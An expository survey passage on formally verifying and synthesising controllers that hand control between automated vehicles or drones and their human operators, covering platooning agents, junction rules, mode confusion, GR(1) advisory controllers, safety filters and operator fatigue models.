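*Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) applied these tools to a convoy in which a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically at short distances. Each following vehicle still has a responsible person on board.

A vehicle that wants to join the middle of a platoon first asks the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back, and agrees to the request once the gap is open. The preprint *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) gives the gap as about 17 metres, compared with 5 metres in normal running. The joining driver then changes lanes by hand, and the agent takes over the driving in stages.

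| What the joining agent believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The leader has not agreed | Sets speed and steering to manual, sends the request and waits |
| The leader has agreed, but the vehicle is not yet in the platoon's lane | Keeps both on manual, calls for the lane change and waits |
| The vehicle is in the lane but too far from the one ahead | Switches on automatic speed control and waits until it is close |
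| The vehicle is in the lane and close enough (under 20 metres in the preprint) | Switches on automatic steering |
| Both controllers are on | Reports success to the leader and waits for confirmation |

The driver asks to leave, the leader authorises it, and the vehicle drops back to the maximum spacing. The agent then switches speed and steering to manual, and the driver changes lanes.

The model therefore represents the driver mainly as a lane change that succeeds or fails. Kamali and colleagues leave out communication between car and driver, though they note that a real vehicle would need a way for the driver to take back control and an indicator showing whether the car is in the platoon. This omission matters if the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through a join, because the first row of the table then applies again and the agent returns speed and steering to manual. The switch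 is instantaneous in the timed model, so a message from another vehicle can return control to the driver with no time budget, and none of the twelve properties in the paper rules this out.

Seven of the twelve are about the agent's code. With $D$ for "the agent does", one of them is, in simplified form:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg B(\text{close}) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg D(\text{steer})$$

If a joining agent never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, it never switches on automatic steering. This has a loophole, because an agent that switched on the steering too early and got close afterwards would also satisfy it. A stronger version uses the operator $\mathbf{W}$ ("unless"):

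$$\neg D(\text{steer})\;\mathbf{W}\;B(\text{close})$$

Now the agent must not switch on the steering until it believes it is close. Kamali and colleagues write their rule against changing lanes without permission in this form, but elsewhere they mostly use the shorter form for brevity.

Another of the seven properties, on leaving the platoon, states that an agent that never believes it has the leader's permission never returns speed control to manual. The written requirements make an exception for emergencies, but this property does not, and no property covers a driver who simply brakes. The proof therefore shows that the agent keeps control when it should, but not that a driver can take it back quickly.

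### Why the platoon needed two model checkers

AJPF cannot verify timing properties, and it is too slow to check a whole platoon. Checking a single agent took about 20 minutes according to the body of the 2017 paper, although its conclusion repeats the preprint's figure of 12 hours. Kamali and colleagues therefore used Uppaal for the remaining five properties. Uppaal is a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. It checked a leader and three followers in under three seconds, but it works on a model of the agents, not on their code.

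They connected the two checks by simplifying a different part of the system for each. For AJPF, they removed the clocks from their models of the vehicle and the radio link. A model without clocks allows every behaviour of the original and more, so any property that holds in all its behaviours also holds in the original. For Uppaal, they removed the agent's internal reasoning and kept only its inputs and outputs, which reduced 1,396 states to 34. They then built the timed version by hand, so a mistake at that stage would mean that Uppaal had checked a slightly different agent from the one in the vehicle.

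The division also depends on the requirements, none of which sets a time limit on a belief, as "within five seconds the agent believes that it has started" would. Handover rules often do set one, for example "if the agent does not believe within ten seconds that the driver has taken over, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre". Engineers could check such a rule in Uppaal by treating the belief as an input signal, but they would be checking the rule on the model, not on the code.

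The Uppaal results include how long a handover takes. The model allows 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change and 5 to 15 seconds for adjusting a gap. Leaving the platoon takes 30 to 50 seconds, and joining takes 50 to 90 seconds. The steps listed for joining add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the model presumably also includes message delays. A lorry at 90 km/h covers 1.25 km in 50 seconds, so its driver would have to ask to leave well before the exit.

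The first model of the vehicle's surroundings wrongly assumed that every requested lane change would succeed. AJPF therefore never explored a run in which the driver failed to change lanes, and did not reveal that the agent had no plan for that case. The researchers discovered the missing plan using a driving simulator. In the corrected version, the driver can fail to change lanes, and the leader then closes the gap and returns to normal running.

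The model still leaves out radio failures. When Kamali and colleagues considered adding the procedures for delayed messages, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

### Rules at a road junction

In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) used the same two tools on three rules of the UK Highway Code. Rule 170 tells drivers to watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap. Rules 171 and 172 cover stop signs and give-way signs.

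They checked 18 properties in Uppaal, including that the car never enters the junction while someone is crossing it. Six repeat earlier properties with two or three road users instead of one. Some set time limits, such as waiting between one and five units of time, which the modellers had to invent because the rules contain none. They also used AJPF to check 12 properties on the agent's code, including that whenever the agent enters the junction, it believes there is a safe gap and nobody in the way. All 30 properties held, and AJPF took at most ten seconds to check each of its 12.

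Translating the rules into logic was harder than checking them. Once the car has looked and found a safe gap with nobody crossing, the formula for rule 170 requires both conditions to last until the car enters. No car can guarantee that, since a pedestrian may step out in the meantime. The formula therefore constrains pedestrians as well as the driver, although the rule is only about how the driver should behave.

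Alves and colleagues say that their model does not distinguish between a vehicle with a responsible driver and one carrying only passengers. In effect, they assume that nobody intervenes. If a driver pressed the accelerator while someone was crossing, the car would enter the junction even if the agent had made every decision correctly. The agent's program also has no plan for asking a person for help. If a junction stays blocked, the agent can only keep watching, whereas a robotaxi might call a remote assistant.

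### Putting the driver into the model

In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) model a convoy with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They write separate C programs for the road and the vehicle, and also for the driver. The simulated driver tires with time at the wheel and difficult terrain, and then reacts more slowly and perceives hazards less well. The programs run in a loop while the model checker CBMC looks for a run that violates a safety property.

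Shaikh and Krishnan took some of their numbers from published experiments, but these did not show how the effects combine. Where data were missing, they let CBMC choose among several candidate formulas. If a property holds for every choice, it doesn't matter which candidate is right. This is a good way to handle ignorance about people, although they tried only simple arithmetic combinations and did not validate the driver model.

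The verification tested whether the vehicle always keeps a safe distance and whether cruise control ever makes the driver more tired. When the route could vary, the tiredness property failed. Cruise control slowed the vehicle to keep a safe distance, which lengthened the journey and made the driver more tired. The safe distance then grew, which slowed the vehicle further. When the driver could override the system, CBMC found a run in which the driver switched to manual, sped up and came too close to the vehicle ahead. Both properties held on a fixed route with cruise control permanently on.

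The cruise control in the model never malfunctions, so the driver never has a fault to correct. Because the model leaves out this main benefit of an override, the last result does not show that drivers should be denied one. The favourable result is also weaker than the two failures. A single counterexample shows that a design can fail, but CBMC explored only 100 rounds of the loop and could not prove that longer runs would be safe.

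Wang and Pinto report that several teams have added psychologist Erik Hollnagel's standard catalogue of observable human errors to task models of the person's job, then used a model checker to search for errors that break a safety property. A takeover, for example, might consist of looking at the road, gripping the wheel, and then steering or braking. If the checker omits the first step, the driver gets control of the car before seeing the traffic. A car that treats any firm steering input as a completed takeover would allow this.

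In *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019) started instead from a cognitive model of the driver written in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. Although they considered only driving on a multi-lane highway, they had to condense the model into a finite Markov process before they could analyse it.

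### When the driver is wrong about who is driving

Car drivers, like pilots, suffer from mode confusion. Shaikh and Krishnan cite research in which up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was on. Drivers interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) described switching off their car's automation by accident, in one case by barely tapping the brake pedal.

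*Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how to search for such cases automatically. The method represents the operator's beliefs as a separate state machine, as in the sixteen-state version of the handover model. A model checker then finds every sequence of events after which those beliefs don't match the machine's actual state. Each sequence shows where the designers should consider changing the machine, the training or the procedures.

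In the accidental brake tap example, the driver doesn't know that the brake switches the system off. As in the four-state handover model, A stands for automated driving, R for a pending request and H for human driving.

| Tick | Event | Actual state | State the driver believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car is driving itself | A | A |
| 1 | The driver's shoe touches the brake, and the automation switches off | H | A |
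| 2 | The road bends and nobody steers | H | A |
| 3 | The car crosses the lane marking, and the driver notices | H | H |

In temporal logic, the property that rules out this mismatch is:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{car}=H \land \text{belief}=A)$$

It fails at tick 1. A warning chime would help only if the driver heard and understood it, which the modeller would have to assume. The braking rule in UN Regulation 157 is a better remedy because it removes this trace without that assumption. When the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car moves from A to R and keeps steering while the driver works out what has happened.

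Another trace is still possible after the repair. The driver presses the button to switch the automation on, but it does not engage because the lane markings are too faint, and the driver lets go of the wheel anyway. The car stays in H throughout, so an alarm that announces mode changes would not sound.

Wang and Pinto note that it is still hard to extract an accurate mental model from a real person. They describe a proposal to build the operator's state machine from questionnaires, then refine it until the analyst has the smallest mental model that is still safe. A carmaker would then at least know the minimum its customers have to understand.

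### Comparing the proof with the running software

The agent proofs depend on the assumption that the rest of the vehicle behaves as its model does. Runtime monitoring tests such assumptions by comparing what the software does with what the model permits. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies it to the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow a planned path.

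Ishii first used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove two properties of a simplified vehicle model. The vehicle stays within a set margin of its path, and it can always reach the next target point at roughly the planned speed. Both properties hold only if the starting position and every later command meet certain conditions. Ishii then ran Autoware on 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators, using a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, and checked whether short stretches of the recordings met those conditions.

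With margins of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 84% of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more realistic one met all the conditions and reached their target. At every margin tested, every stretch that met the conditions reached its target. The proof's conclusion therefore held for the real software whenever its conditions were met, but at the margins above, roughly a fifth of the stretches did not meet them. Seven tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other failed without producing a recording to test.

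Ishii's monitor analyses recordings after the event, and the study includes no driver. Ishii considers the monitor fast enough to run live, and a vehicle agent could then request a takeover whenever the proof stopped applying. This would probably annoy drivers with far more requests than they could usefully answer, even if the violations came in clusters. In the simpler simulator, a new stretch began at least every 1.5 seconds, and about 7% of stretches started correctly and then broke a condition, though some of those still reached their target. Ishii also cites work that uses a monitor as a safeguard for a neural-network controller, which avoids calling the driver for every violation.

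Other researchers are extending proofs to camera input. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) examines two small neural networks that steer a simulated car from camera images alone. Its method takes two images from the same camera position, such as one in clear weather and one in fog, and considers every blend of the two. A verifier then calculates a bound on the steering error across all the blends. The method correctly predicted every outcome on the simulated highway and flagged further possible failures that nobody had tested by driving. The study covered only fog, night and low sun, and left rain, snow and glare for later work. The guarantee also covers only blends of images that the engineers chose, and real fog may not look like any of them.

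## Building a controller that calls the driver in time

Model checking starts from a vehicle agent that someone has already written, whereas synthesis constructs a controller from the specification, if a controller that meets it exists. For cars in traffic, there is often no such controller, because it would have to meet the specification whatever other road users do, and a single uncooperative driver can make that impossible.

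When no controller exists, the algorithm can also work out which moves by other traffic would make the car fail. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, use these moves to decide when a car should call its driver. Their car drives itself until traffic makes one of a chosen few of them, and then asks the driver to take over.

### Four criteria from a policy statement

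The design has three components. An automatic controller drives the car. A human operator can replace its outputs at any time, for example by pressing a pedal or taking the wheel. An advisory controller monitors the traffic and sets a true-or-false signal called *auto*. When *auto* becomes false, the car issues a transition demand.

Li and colleagues derived their requirements from NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, published in May 2013, which sorted automation into five levels, from 0 to 4. At Level 2, the system could give up control without warning. At Level 3, drivers no longer had to watch the road constantly, but they had to be available occasionally, and the car had to give them enough time to take over. NHTSA's example was a car that recognises roadworks ahead and signals the driver to resume control, and its press release gave the Google car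 as another. The statement listed how best to hand over control as a research question, along with whether drivers should always be able to override the system or only "when appropriate".

From this, Li and colleagues drew four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | The advisory controller decides from what has happened so far, including the traffic's latest move, and not from predictions |
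| Minimally intervening | It keeps the cost of calling the driver as low as possible, according to a stated cost function |
| Prescient | It calls at least $T$ steps before the automatic controller could reach an unsafe state, where $T$ is the driver's response time |
| Conditionally correct | The automatic controller stays safe until the call and for $T-1$ steps after it |

The controller must warn the driver early without making predictions. This is possible because the algorithm works out in advance, for every situation, how soon traffic could force a failure. On the road, the monitor only has to recognise the current situation.

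### From a counterstrategy to an alarm

The specification has the form

$$\psi_{\text{env}} \rightarrow \psi_{\text{sys}},$$

which means that if the environment (here, the other traffic) behaves as assumed, the car meets its guarantees. Both sides use a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1). It allows conditions on the starting state, rules for single steps, and events that must keep recurring. The restriction saves a great deal of computing. According to *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification in full temporal logic, but only singly exponentially in GR(1).

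The algorithm treats synthesis as a game in which the traffic moves first at each step and the car replies. If the car has no strategy that always wins, the traffic has one, called a counterstrategy. Li and colleagues turn it into an alarm in six steps:

1. Draw the counterstrategy as a graph. Each node is a situation, and each edge is a hostile move by the traffic followed by a legal reply from the car.
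2. Mark the failures. Some are dead ends, where the traffic has a move to which the car has no legal reply. Others are loops, where the car breaks no rule but never achieves something it is supposed to keep achieving, like a car waiting to merge into traffic that never leaves a gap. Collapse each loop into a single node, so that the graph has no cycles.
3. Remove every node that is $T-1$ steps or fewer from a failure, since a call from there would come too late.
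4. Give each remaining edge a weight, which is the cost of calling the driver when the traffic makes that move.
5. Find the minimum cut, the cheapest set of edges that separates every starting situation from the removed nodes.
6. Turn each cut edge into an assumption of the form $\mathbf{G}\,(a \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{X}\,b)$: in situation $a$, the traffic does not make move $b$ next. Add these assumptions to the specification and synthesise the automatic controller from the result. The advisory controller checks the assumptions during the drive and calls the driver as soon as one fails.

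Step 3, read literally, also deletes the edges that lead into the removed nodes. But the worked examples cut edges of this kind, so the minimum-cut computation has to treat them as edges into the danger zone.

An edge into a failure has weight 1. Any other edge, leaving a node $q$, has weight

$$\frac{\text{pen}(q) \times \text{len}(q)}{c(q)},$$

where $\text{len}(q)$ is the number of steps from $q$ to the nearest failure and $c(q)$ is the number of moves open to the traffic at $q$. The engineer chooses the penalty $\text{pen}(q)$, which must be small enough to keep the weight below 1. Early calls cost more because the driver then spends longer driving. Dividing by $c(q)$ reflects the assumption that the traffic picks each of its moves with equal probability, so any one move is less likely when there are many.

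### Following a car that another car can hide

The main example is a road with two lanes of five squares each, numbered 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 in one lane and 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 in the other. Car A is automated and has to keep car B in sight. It can see two squares ahead unless another car is in the way. A starts on square 4 with B directly ahead on 6, and car C is behind them in the other lane, on 1. In each step, A and C can move up to two squares forward, and B can move up to one. Cars may not share a square, and two cars side by side may not cross each other's paths.

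C can prevent this in two steps. First, B moves to 8 and C moves to 5. C can then cut across into 8 as B moves to 10, which puts C between A and B. If A has moved to 6 by then, the crossing rule stops it from swerving into 7 for a better view. No controller can rule this out, so the specification is unrealisable.

With $T = 1$, the algorithm produced three assumptions, all about the first step. When A is on 4, B on 6 and C on 1, the traffic does not next make any of these moves:

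| B's next square | C's next square |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 |

The first row, for example, becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((A{=}4 \land B{=}6 \land C{=}1) \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{X}\,(B{=}8 \land C{=}5)\big).$$

If the traffic makes one of these moves, the car calls its driver. In the last two rows, B has not moved and C has only come closer. Li and colleagues list only two positions from which C can force a failure in one step, and both have B on 8 and C on 5. The calls in the last two rows therefore seem to come earlier than $T = 1$ requires, presumably because the cost function gave an early cut a lower value.

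To check the assumptions, the monitor also needs data showing that C is on square 1, but A can see only squares 3 to 6 from its starting position. A real car would therefore need a rear-facing sensor, which the example doesn't mention.

The example does not work for a slower driver. The position with B on 8 and C on 5 is one step from the start, so with $T = 2$ the algorithm would remove the start and have nothing left to cut. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every failure is at least $T$ steps from every starting situation. A real car could enforce this by keeping its automation off in a starting position like this one.

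### A longer response time on a small graph

A graph with longer routes to failure shows the effect of $T$ more clearly. Suppose a road narrows from two lanes to one at $J$, and the car fails if it reaches $F$. It may start in the left lane or the right:

$$L_3 \rightarrow L_2 \rightarrow J \rightarrow F \qquad\qquad R_3 \rightarrow R_2 \rightarrow J \rightarrow F$$

At each node, the traffic has two equally likely moves. The hostile one takes the car one step closer to $F$, and the harmless one ends the danger, so $c = 2$. With a penalty of 0.6 everywhere, the edges leaving $L_3$ and $R_3$ cost $0.6 \times 3/2 = 0.9$ each, those leaving $L_2$ and $R_2$ cost 0.6 each, and the edge from $J$ to $F$ costs 1.

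| Edges cut | Total cost | Allowed when | Share of trips with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J \rightarrow F$ | 1.0 | $T = 1$ | 1 in 8 |
| $L_2 \rightarrow J$ and $R_2 \rightarrow J$ | 1.2 | $T \leq 2$ | 1 in 4 |
| $L_3 \rightarrow L_2$ and $R_3 \rightarrow R_2$ | 1.8 | $T \leq 3$ | 1 in 2 |

The minimum-weight allowed cut is the top row for $T = 1$, the middle row for $T = 2$ and the bottom row for $T = 3$. Cutting early in one lane and late in the other has weight 1.5 and is never the minimum. Each extra step of response time moves the call one step earlier and doubles how often the driver is called. The traffic would take the car to $F$ on only one trip in eight, so at $T = 3$ three out of four calls turn out to be unnecessary. At $T = 4$ no cut exists.

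### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm produces a fully automatic controller if the specification is realisable. They also prove that it otherwise produces a controller with a human in the loop that meets all four criteria, provided that failures are far enough from the start and that the counterstrategy forces a failure as quickly as possible.

"Minimally intervening" is the weakest of the four, because it holds only for the chosen cost function. If the penalty in the small graph falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the middle cut has a cost of 0.8, which makes it the minimum cut even at $T = 1$. The controller is still minimal according to the theorem, but it now calls the driver on twice as many trips, and a step earlier than it needs to. The weights also account for how likely the traffic is to make a move from a given node, but not for how often the car gets to that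 node, so their sum is not the expected number of calls. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's thesis (2017), presents the choice of edges as an advantage, since cutting near the start gives a cautious controller and cutting near the failure gives a less cautious one. That seems a fairer description than "minimal".

The assumption of random traffic affects only the weights, and Li and colleagues say that other probabilities would work too. If real drivers cut in more often than assumed, the car may not call the driver at the best point, but it still calls at least $T$ steps ahead.

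Everything else depends on $T$, a single fixed number. Li and colleagues mention reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, taken from a 1982 report on how drivers react to things on the road. The people in that report were presumably already driving. A Level 3 driver may have to put down a phone first, and takeover times vary widely between people and situations. Studies also don't all measure the same interval, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 review, had to exclude some that defined takeover time differently. Li and colleagues also don't specify how long a step lasts. If it lasts a second, the ten-second wait in UN Regulation 157 corresponds to $T = 10$, which a road of ten squares cannot represent.

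The theorem does not cover what happens after the driver takes over. The model allows the human operator to respond to traffic in any way, so the driver could steer straight into car C without contradicting the proof. It also assumes that the driver does take over. Of the four states in the handover model, the method includes automated driving, a pending request and human driving, but not the minimal risk manoeuvre for a driver who never responds. Eiras and colleagues address part of this gap with their cognitive model of the driver. They look for the driver assistance that gives the human and the car together the highest probability of satisfying a property. This guarantee is weaker, but it includes the person's driving.

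### When an assumption fails

A specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" is true whenever an assumption is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise either by winning or by injuring a player.

This matters most in the $T-1$ steps after a call, when an assumption has just failed and the driver is not yet in control. Conditional correctness requires the automatic controller to remain safe during this time, but the formula used to build the controller no longer constrains it. Li and colleagues only sketch the proof, which counts steps in a graph where the car always makes legal moves. They don't explain why a controller synthesised from the implication would keep making them. An engineer could fix this by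 adding an explicit requirement to obey the safety rules for $T-1$ steps after any call. The published example could not have revealed the problem, because it uses $T = 1$ and so has no such steps.

A controller might also cause its assumptions about the environment to fail. *Realizability Is Not Enough* describes synthesised robot controllers that can make their environment unable to meet the assumptions. For example, a car might block a lane until the vehicle behind has to make a forbidden move, leaving the driver to handle the difficult part of the drive. The usual way of solving GR(1) games prevents some of this, because the car must obey its step-by-step rules until the traffic breaks one of its own. However, the car can still provoke the traffic into breaking a rule while obeying its own rules.

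Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, require the controller always to leave the environment able to meet the assumptions made about it, and they don't treat the environment as hostile. Their example is a cleaning robot that must visit every room as long as the doors keep opening. A hostile environment would shut each door just as the robot arrived, which real doors don't do. Their controller computes a strategy in advance for every combination of doors that might keep opening, then learns from observation which one to use. In their benchmarks, it needed up to a few hundred steps to settle on the right strategy. That may be acceptable for a cleaning robot, but a car that has just met an aggressively driven lorry has much less time.

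Calling a human is a cruder answer to the same problem. Bloem and colleagues note that it is an option only in some settings, but they like the idea of comparing the environment's actual behaviour with a counterstrategy. With this comparison, the car does not raise an alarm merely because traffic could defeat it in theory.

Engineers can also find the missing assumptions without a counterstrategy graph. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) extracts them from the part of the specification that makes it unrealisable. This avoids having to store the whole graph to put weights on it, a practical weakness of the 2014 method. However engineers find the assumptions, the car's sensors must be able to check them. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), three of the 2014 method's four inventors wrote that extracting such assumptions was feasible "in simple cases" and that practical use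 would take more research.

### Giving control back

Li and colleagues offer only a suggestion for returning control to the car. While the person drives, the advisory controller continues to monitor the traffic. Once the car reaches a state from which the automatic controller could again meet the specification under its assumptions, the car signals to the driver that it is ready to take over. Sadigh's thesis repeated the suggestion three years later and still left alternatives for future work.

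The rule needs at least one addition. Returning control is a new start for the automatic controller, so the theorem's condition applies again, and every failure must be at least $T$ steps away. A car that takes control exactly $T$ steps from a failure may still call the driver back after the next hostile move. A buffer of a few more steps would prevent this but lengthen the stretches of manual driving. The cost function can't be used to choose the buffer because it doesn't penalize switching back and forth.

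Other systems use the torque the driver applies to the wheel to determine who steers. In a driving simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation gave up the steering entirely when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres. Once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back unless the driver intervened again. This is convenient after a brief correction, but someone driving straight ahead with a light grip also applies very little torque, so the automation could take over when they didn't mean to give up the steering.

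Li and colleagues' rule checks whether the software can handle the traffic, while the torque rule checks whether the driver seems to have stopped steering. A car that used only the torque rule could take back control in the middle of the situation that had made it call the driver. Requiring both conditions and a deliberate confirmation by the driver would be safer, since a driver who doesn't notice that the car has taken back control is experiencing mode confusion.

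### Steering freely inside a safe set

Li and colleagues gave the person final authority. They thought it unsafe to let an automatic controller override a human, because engineers can hardly model the whole environment. In much of the later work, software has final authority. The person steers all the time, and the software changes a command only if that command would take the vehicle out of a set of states from which it can still stay safe.

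Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications*, call such software a guiding controller. Their example is a remote driver who can park in either a narrow space or a wide one, and the software doesn't know which the driver prefers. Working backwards from each space, it calculates all the states from which the car can still park there without a collision, even if small disturbances push it off course. At every moment, this gives a set of permitted commands for each space. If the driver's command belongs to at least one of the sets, the car carries it out unchanged. If not, the software picks a permitted command $u$ for some space $i$ that minimises

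$$\frac{\lVert u - u^{H} \rVert}{b(i)},$$

where $u^{H}$ is the driver's command and $b(i)$ is the estimated probability that the driver wants space $i$. The correction is therefore small and leans towards the space the driver seems to be aiming for.

They prove that if both spaces are reachable at the start, at least one remains reachable whatever the driver does. They also tried the method on a small robotic car, which an operator drove using a steering wheel, pedals and a video link over 4G. In the run they report, the operator chose the wide space. The software corrected some commands, and after 4.6 seconds it calculated that the narrow space was no longer reachable. The car parked without hitting anything.

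The theorem guarantees that the car can still park, but not that it will, since a driver who leaves the car standing in the middle of the car park keeps both spaces reachable forever. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) discusses this limit for robots that share a task with a person. Software that blocks only dangerous moves cannot ensure progress, because two partners can get in each other's way indefinitely without doing anything unsafe. The paper's robot first adapts to what the person is doing, and asks for a specific change only when adapting is not enough. It is certain to complete its task only if the person eventually does what it asks. This is close to the aim of minimal intervention, but the robot asks for a particular move instead of handing over the whole job.

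Designers also have to decide which commands the software may change. Schimpe, Majstorovic and Diermeyer (2022), in *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving*, leave the steering to the remote driver and override only the speed. Their software slows the vehicle enough for it to stop safely whichever way the driver turns the wheel. It samples possible future paths and plans for the riskiest, so the protection depends on the sample including the worst one. Checking commands can also delay them. In a test with a model race car, the software in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) held each of the driver's commands for 250 milliseconds to analyse it first.

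The largest of these experiments with people took place in a racing simulator. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared two kinds of safety filter with unassisted driving. One filter does nothing until the car reaches the edge of the safe set, and then takes over completely. The other starts earlier and looks for the command closest to the driver's own that keeps the safety margin from shrinking too fast. If $h$ is the margin, a rule of this kind is

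$$h_{\text{next}} \geq (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{now}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, for instance, the car may lose at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step.

The 83 participants drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with one of the filters or none. The gentler filter intervened during 30% of the driving time and the last-moment filter during 20%, but the gentler one changed the driver's commands by about 40% less on average. Its users felt more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of unassisted drivers. This counts against measuring intervention by frequency alone, although the participants were volunteers from one university who could not feel the car move. Having commands adjusted on a racetrack is also much less disruptive than having to put down a book and take the wheel.

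The gentler filter clearly reduced how often drivers left the track, but its reduction in collisions was not statistically significant. The filter relies on a neural network's estimate of the safe set, not a proven boundary, and Oh and colleagues do not claim that it prevents every collision. They trained the network without treating the opposing car as hostile, because a hostile car could always swerve into the driver's car, and the filter would have had to forbid overtaking.

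## Modelling an operator who gets tired, busy or distracted

People slow down and make more mistakes as they tire or take on more work, which Li and colleagues' fixed response time $T$ can't represent. A probabilistic operator model can represent this by giving the person several states, such as rested and tired, each with its own chances of success. A solver then looks for the vehicle behaviour that works best with such a person.

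### A camera operator who tires

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) presents a model of this kind for a surveillance drone. The drone does most of the flying itself and must collect images at waypoints on a road network. The operator steers the camera and sends the drone round the waypoint again if the image is poor. At three of the six waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also chooses which road the drone takes next. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

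| Part of the operator model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Workload | Low or high, with equal probability |
| Proficiency | The probability of a good image, with a lower value for high workload |
| Fatigue threshold | The number of camera tasks after which the operator counts as tired |
| Fatigue discount | A factor that multiplies both probabilities once the operator is tired |
| Road choice | A fixed probability for each road at each checkpoint |

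In the main example, the probability of a good image is 0.9 at low workload and 0.8 at high workload, so a rested operator succeeds with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.85.$$

If the attempts are independent, an image takes $1/0.85$ attempts on average, or about 1.18. A fatigue discount of 0.7 lowers the probability of success per attempt from 0.85 to 0.595 and raises the average to about 1.68 attempts. Each extra circuit takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 units per waypoint. Flying between neighbouring points takes 60 units, so a tired operator delays this drone much less than a badly chosen road does.

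The drone has its own Markov decision process, whose 63 states are the six waypoints, eight angles of approach around each, and nine points along the roads. Feng and colleagues combine the two models by making them share the actions "loiter" and "fly". When the operator model moves on after a good image, for example, the drone model has to fly on in the same step. The combined model has around 60,000 states, which is small for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker they used.

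The operator's half of the model contains only probabilities and no open choices. The solver resolves any open choice in the way that is best for the mission, so if the choice of road were left open, the model would represent an operator who always picks the best road for the mission.

The solver can also handle two aims at once. For a mission covering three waypoints, Feng and colleagues wanted a short flight and few visits to restricted zones. The fastest plan takes about 400 time units on average, with 0.75 expected visits, while a plan with no visits takes at least 1,040. Both are Pareto optimal, which means that no other plan improves on one aim without doing worse on the other. The safe plan takes about 640 units longer, which is more than the time needed for ten flights between neighbouring points. This may be partly because the drone can turn back from a road the operator has chosen,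 return to the checkpoint and wait for a safer choice.

The best plan can also depend on the operator. In another example, the drone has to cover the same three waypoints on as little fuel as possible. The best plan uses 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoids restricted zones, but 5 units with one who tends to fly through them, perhaps because of poor training. The second plan saves fuel by relying on the operator's bad habit of crossing a restricted zone, which the aim didn't penalise because it counted only fuel. When designers adapt a vehicle to its operator, the aim therefore has to include every risk that matters.

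Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, and they call these operator values "fictional", though they chose them to match trends in research on human performance. In one study they cite, people watching for rare signals responded less often after as little as three minutes, and their response rate levelled off at 70–80% of its starting level. A discount of 0.7 is at the bottom of that range. But fatigue in the model depends on the number of completed tasks, not on time, so an operator who watches an empty screen for an hour doesn't tire.

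### When nobody knows which road the operator will take

The road probabilities are the hardest part of this model to justify. They depend on the map, and an operator may redirect the drone because of something the model doesn't contain. Feng and colleagues therefore also treat the mission as a game in which the operator may choose any road and any angle of approach, and the drone needs a strategy that works whatever the operator chooses. The researchers consider this the right model when designers can't or don't want to restrict what operators do, though they don't believe that operators are hostile.

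If the drone has to visit all six waypoints, a completely free operator can make the mission fail by sending it round the same three forever. To prevent this, the game includes a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. Suppose the mission needs one particular road, and the worst possible operator never picks it. With a delegation probability of 0.5, it takes an average of two visits to the checkpoint before the drone gets to choose. With 0.1 it takes an average of ten, and with 0 the drone never gets to choose.

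Feng and colleagues argue that this probability is easier to measure than the choice of roads, because it isn't tied to one map. An employer could count how often each operator delegates in training. Feng and colleagues suggest that the probability might rise when operators are tired or busy, but they leave this for a later model.

Assuming so little makes the guarantee much weaker. The mission with three waypoints can finish even if the operator never delegates, but its expected time rises to about 3,500 units.

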